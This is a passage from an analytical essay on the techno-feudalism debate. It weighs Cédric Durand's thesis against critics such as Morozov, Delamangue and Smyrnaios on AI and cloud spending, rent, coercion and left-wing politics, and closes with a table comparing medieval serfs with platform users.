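Durand is right that spending alone settles little, since a techno-feudal theory can be consistent with the $320 billion in spending. Even Yanis Varoufakis, who thinks capitalism is already dead, accepts in ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* that Big Tech's wealth comes from "gigantic investments in dynamic assets" and not from lazily collecting rent. Durand also granted in 2022 that many leading technology firms rose through sustained investment in research and physical infrastructure.

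However, Durand's comparison with feudal lords has a flaw, which a passage he quotes from Perry Anderson helps to show. Anderson contrasted rivalry between lords, who fought over a fixed amount of land, with rivalry between capitalists, who can all expand at once because manufacturing has no fixed limit. A castle helped its owner hold or seize land but didn't add any, whereas a new data centre adds computing power that somebody can use. The lord's mill would be a closer comparison than his castle, because it ground grain, and lords often forced peasants to use it and pay. Like the platform in the last row of the table, the mill's owner could be both useful and exploitative.

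Some of the money may be wasted, serving neither production nor predation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, an article in the journal tripleC, argues that AI companies' valuations reflect speculative expectations more than surplus already earned, and casts doubt on AI's ability to end stagnation. A data centre without paying customers would be a bad investment on both Morozov's account and Durand's.

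Prices are a better guide than spending, because a seller whose customers are trapped has little reason to lower prices. The price evidence since Morozov's article mostly supports him. The price of a given level of AI performance has kept falling steeply, so companies pay far less than they used to for AI to do a fixed task.

Durand has an answer to this as well. He argued in 2022 that platforms begin with free or attractive terms to draw in as many users as possible, so low prices now are compatible with high ones later. The argument is reasonable, but it would fit almost any price unless he also said when prices should rise.

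Durand's claim of predation is more convincing for the cloud than for the models that run on it. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to profit from AI because developers need ever more of their computing power, whichever model succeeds. The three companies can also absorb losses that would ruin a smaller firm. Competition between AI developers could keep driving down the price of an answer while the owners of the data centres collect a growing share of what the developers earn. If cloud fees rose faster than the cost of providing the service, and customers stayed because moving was too expensive, Durand would have a clear case of predation even while AI developers were cutting their prices.

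## Whether the relation is feudal or simply capitalist

A cloud company that overcharges trapped customers may be predatory without being feudal, since capitalist monopolists have often done the same. Durand's critics, the sharpest of whom are fellow Marxists, can therefore agree with him about what the companies do and still reject the word "feudal".

### How broadly to define capitalism

Morozov opened this dispute in 2022 by arguing that platform power needs no feudal label, because capitalists have always used force and political power as well. They relied on slavery, colonial conquest and cheap resources taken from poor countries. Those who treat extra-economic coercion as the mark of feudalism may instead conclude, when they see companies growing rich through legal monopolies and state support, that capitalism is giving way to something older.

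Morozov draws on a dispute from the 1970s. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein described capitalism as a world trading system in which rich countries drain surplus from poor ones, often by force. Robert Brenner, whose view of serfdom Durand shares, objected that trade and plunder could not by themselves explain capitalism. He argued that it began in the English countryside, when producers lost secure access to land and had to compete in markets, which forced them to cut costs and improve their methods. A company that earns its money from tolls and political favours is hardly capitalist by Brenner's standard, but quite ordinary by Wallerstein's. Morozov leans towards Wallerstein, and thinks techno-feudalism looks plausible mainly to people who start from Brenner's narrow definition.

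Durand grants that a broad definition of capitalism accounts better for the many ways capitalists have made money, but he thinks the narrow one better captures capitalism's distinctive drive to produce more. He has a point, because if capitalism includes every method of getting rich, no evidence about platforms could show that it had ended. But Morozov needs only the weaker claim that a company's reliance on political power for its income doesn't prove it has left capitalism, and Durand doesn't refute that.

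Morozov also takes an argument from Marx, who held that a capitalist with no workers would still earn a profit because competition spreads the surplus across firms. Morozov's example is an automated car wash, whose owner is not a feudal lord just because machines do the washing. So a platform's income can come from surplus produced by other firms' workers and still be ordinary profit. Durand therefore has to rely on the other part of his definition of rent, control of something scarce. He can fairly say that Google differs from a car wash in this respect, since anyone with some money can open another car wash.

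Morozov also doubts that users' data explain Google's profits. He compares Google with Spotify, which spent about $10 billion on music licences between 2006 and 2018 and kept losing money. Google pays most publishers nothing to index their pages, then sells advertising beside the results. If free indexing is the main source of its profit, the glebe metaphor overstates the importance of data. But Google's rivals can also index the web for free, so free indexing helps to explain why search is profitable but not why one company gets most of the business.

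### What remains after the concession on Bois

Durand has given up the first half of Guy Bois's definition of feudalism, small individual production, and kept the second, the levy. In 2025 he went further, calling the present the "antithesis" of individual production and the idea of a return to the Middle Ages absurd. He follows the Belgian economist Ernest Mandel, who argued that capitalism makes people's work increasingly interdependent. Mandel expected this to prepare the way for socialism, but Durand thinks it has turned "regressive" because a few firms own the means of coordinating everyone else. He still calls the dependence feudal, along with the blurred line between economics and politics and a form of predation that works by extending control.

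But the two halves of Bois's formula are hard to separate. Lords needed force because a peasant household could feed itself. Someone who sells phone cases on Amazon can't live off her stock. She has to reach customers to earn money, and that need is enough to make her pay Amazon's fees. Once Durand drops the self-sufficient producer, he loses the reason the levy had to rest on force.

In his 2022 reply, Durand tries to supply a political constraint by arguing that owners increasingly depend on governments to guarantee their monopolies and underwrite financial speculation. Governments do both, but they also granted monopolies to trading companies in the seventeenth century, and few people would call the East India Company's shareholders feudal for that reason.

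Louis Delamangue (2026), in *Mélenchon and Technofeudalism*, adds that the word "rent" covers two things. A feudal lord exploited the serf directly by taking rent as labour or produce. Under capitalism, employers obtain a surplus from their workers, and landlords or monopolists then take a cut of it. Durand's platforms take a cut, so by this test their rent is capitalist. Durand might reply that the proportions matter, since he expects the system to change only when appropriation exceeds exploitation. Yet even if platforms took most of the surplus, wage workers would still be producing it for employers. I find no answer to this in his replies to Morozov.

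Delamangue's other point about rent is weaker. He says a monopolist's rent is temporary, because competitors or governments can end it, whereas Durand's comparison of data with land implies permanence. Durand probably exaggerates how permanent the platforms' positions are. But capitalist landowners also draw rent for generations, so permanence wouldn't make the income feudal.

### Force and labour

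Serfs had to work for their lords, but people who search the web seem neither to be forced nor to be working. Nikos Smyrnaios (2026), in *Beyond techno-feudalism*, reports two versions of this objection to Varoufakis's theory. Nicholas Vrousalis argued in 2025 that lords extracted labour services by direct coercion, while "cloud capital", Varoufakis's name for the machinery platforms use to steer behaviour, doesn't physically constrain users. Vrousalis also denies that capturing people's attention is stealing their labour. Sébastien Broca made a related argument in 2017, that someone who types a query into Google wants information and leaves data behind only as a side effect. Since Marx, work has implied a conscious purpose, so in Broca's view merely giving off data isn't work.

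The point about labour is awkward for Varoufakis, who says that users work. *Technofeudalism Is Just Capitalism*, in the journal Catalyst, quotes him on "willing cloud serfs volunteering to labour for nothing". *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, in American Affairs, lists uploading videos and writing restaurant reviews among his examples. People do those things on purpose, so Broca's argument about searching doesn't fully rebut them.

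Durand can accept the labour objection more easily, because he treats platform income as rent and doesn't think that information creates value by itself. But accepting it weakens his comparison with serfs, whose labour fed their lords. A person who uses Google Maps to find a dentist may be bound to the platform, but on Durand's account she produces no surplus. The surplus comes from employees of the firms that buy Google's advertising. Drivers and marketplace sellers fit the comparison better, since they pay the platform out of what they earn.

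The objection about force applies directly to Durand, because the half of Bois's definition that he kept requires a political or extra-economic constraint. Vrousalis stresses physical force a little too much, since custom, courts and the lack of anywhere to go did much to keep serfs at work, though force backed the courts. Amazon can ruin a seller by closing her account, but it can't send men to bring her back if she leaves. This kind of economic pressure isn't new either. American Affairs points out that French farmers were protesting about supermarkets' buying power by the 1960s.

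Durand might do better with a political definition of feudalism. Morozov observes that non-Marxist historians tend to associate the word with private rulers who make their own rules and leave their subjects no appeal to an impartial law. A marketplace that writes the sellers' rules, judges complaints and suspends offenders somewhat resembles such a ruler. But feudalism in this sense contrasts with the rule of law, and a society can have plenty of private power while its economy remains capitalist. Some medievalists would also reject this definition. Elizabeth Brown argued in 1974 that historians should abandon the term because it forces very different societies into one model.

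### Whether the label misdirects politics

Part of the French dispute concerns La France insoumise (France Unbowed), the left-wing party that Jean-Luc Mélenchon founded. Durand holds a chair at its think tank, and Mélenchon has called him one of the movement's key intellectual references. In October 2025, Frédéric Lordon, whose theory of institutions Durand uses, asked whether the party deserves to call itself anticapitalist. Novak (2026), in *Is France Unbowed Anticapitalist?*, summarises his answer as "not yet, and perhaps not seriously". Lordon fears that talk of techno-feudalism lets the left avoid a break with capitalism itself.

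Delamangue argues that if the main conflict is between platform owners and everyone who depends on them, the dominated group consists of users and consumers, which is much broader than the working class and includes employers. Durand draws the same conclusion when he calls for an "anti-techno-feudal front" that would include "fractions of capital at loggerheads with Big Tech". Delamangue asks whether Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, is now supposed to be an ally. He finds such an alliance especially perverse in France, where wage earners rose from about 70 percent of the workforce in 1960 to 88 percent in the early 2020s.

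Durand had answered a milder version of this objection in 2022, when Morozov warned that attacking techno-feudalism might make ordinary capitalism look good. Durand replied that the two critiques are compatible, because if his hypothesis is wrong, the older case against capitalism still stands, and if it is right, the left will understand its new opponents. He compared this to Pascal's wager, in which the believer has everything to gain and nothing to lose. That reasoning suits a researcher, but a political movement has to choose its allies. A union that sets aside its quarrel with a supermarket chain to fight Amazon loses something if the hypothesis is false.

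His later answer is that the matter is urgent. In Durand, in *Le techno-féodalisme est un Léviathan de pacotille*, the alliance between Donald Trump and the technology bosses becomes a new stage in the rise of techno-feudal lords. Durand's reply of December 2025 gives examples of companies taking over the work of the state:

- Elon Musk's allies in the Department of Government Efficiency, together with contracts for the software company Palantir, were bringing government and private data under company control.
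- Executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI joined a new army body while keeping their jobs.
- Amazon, Walmart, Facebook and X were planning their own currencies, with the US government encouraging stablecoins, which are private digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value.

He fears that governments will lose the administrative capacity that any left-wing programme would need, leaving an anticapitalist party that won an election with little means of governing.

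The currency example, which Durand considers the most important, is less clear than he suggests. The American stablecoin law of July 2025 requires issuers to hold dollars, short-term government debt or similar assets against their tokens. A company that issues such a token gains influence over payments but still relies on the state's money. The government contracts are also ambiguous, because Palantir gains access and income while the government gains a more powerful tool for watching people. Morozov had already complained in 2022 that Durand neglected the American state's part in building Silicon Valley, including through military spending and surveillance.

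Companies can also hold political power without being feudal. Delamangue gives the example of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a Belgian mining company. When Katanga seceded from the newly independent Congo in 1960, the company financed the secessionist government and paid for mercenaries. Delamangue calls this imperialism, and he would speak of a new mode of production only if exploitation itself became political and economic at once, as it was under feudal lords. Durand himself remarks that China keeps its technology companies under control, which suggests that their power depends heavily on what governments choose to do.

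Durand wants public control of the digital infrastructure, so that data can serve democratic and ecological planning. In an interview with Velásquez (2025), he suggested turning the big technology companies into public monopolies. If nationalisation proves impossible, he would at least put state representatives on their boards. He also wants countries outside the United States and China to protect and develop their own digital services together. The subtitle of his 2026 book calls this goal "cyber-ecosocialism" (Williams, 2026, *Book review*). He thinks these services improve with size, so public monopoly suits his economics better than breaking the companies up. Delamangue argues that the plan relies on a state that is itself tied to capital.

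### Two rival names

Smyrnaios proposes "digital imperialism", building on Herbert Schiller, who argued from the late 1960s that the media and information industries were central to American power abroad. His account combines monopoly, a changing class of oligarchs, the military role of technology companies, rivalry between capitalist powers, and the platforms' control over public debate. It explains some things that the glebe doesn't, such as why the US government supports American platforms overseas, or why owning a social network matters even when it earns little. It explains less well why a small shop can't afford to leave a marketplace, which is the question Durand started from.

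The economist Cecilia Rikap, who joined the debate in New Left Review in 2023, writes of "intellectual monopoly capitalism". In her account, universities, start-ups and open-source programmers do much of the research, and a few companies turn the results into assets they control. The glebe describes people who depend on a finished platform, so it leaves out the researchers who helped build it and may never have been its customers. Her view is close to Durand's, and in 2021 they published an article together titled *Intellectual Monopoly Capitalism*. So a year after his book on techno-feudalism, Durand was willing to describe much the same power as a form of capitalism.

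### The serf and the platform user, point by point

| | Medieval serf | Platform user, driver or seller |
|---|---|---|
| What makes leaving hard? | The lord's legal claim, and the lack of land and food elsewhere | Losing contacts, customers, data or ratings |
| How does the tie begin? | Usually at birth | By signing up |
| How many lords? | One with a claim to the person | Often several |
| What does the lord owe? | Customary duties | Whatever contract and law require |
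| How secure is the position? | Custom usually protected it | The owner can suspend or close the account |

The clearest difference between serfs and platform users is the legal bond. Paul Hyams, a historian of English serfdom, describes how a lord could go to the royal courts to recover a villein (serf) who had fled. No platform has a comparable claim on someone who deletes an account. A marketplace seller is closer to a shop tenant who stays because moving would be expensive.

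Marc Bloch, in *Feudal Society*, describes servile status as hereditary. He also found free people who gave themselves to a lord in return for protection, which looks a little like signing up for a platform, but their children inherited the bond. A Facebook user's daughter starts without an account, though she may well feel the pressure Durand has in mind to open one because all her friends have.

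A serf might hold land from a second lord, but only one lord could claim him as his man, whereas many drivers and shoppers use several platforms. This needn't give them much freedom, since Freyberg-Inan (2026), in *Superhighway to serfdom*, expects freer movement between companies' virtual worlds to strengthen the leading corporations. But depending on several companies in this way would make their position like a wage worker's rather than a serf's.

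Lords had obligations besides protection, which they didn't always meet, and custom could define these quite specifically. George Homans, who studied thirteenth-century English villages, described lords who had to feed the tenants they called out for extra work at harvest. A platform's duties come from its contract, which it can usually rewrite, and from public law. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account.

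Serfs may have had more security than marketplace sellers have today. The royal courts wouldn't protect an English villein's land against his lord, but the custom of the manor usually let him keep it and, for a fee, pass it on to an heir. John Hatcher argued in 1981 that custom also limited what lords could charge, so that many villeins paid less than a free tenant would have on the open market. Brenner, whom Durand follows, put more weight on lords' power to raise their demands arbitrarily. If Hatcher is right, a marketplace seller today has less protection against a rise in fees than many thirteenth-century serfs had against a rise in rent.
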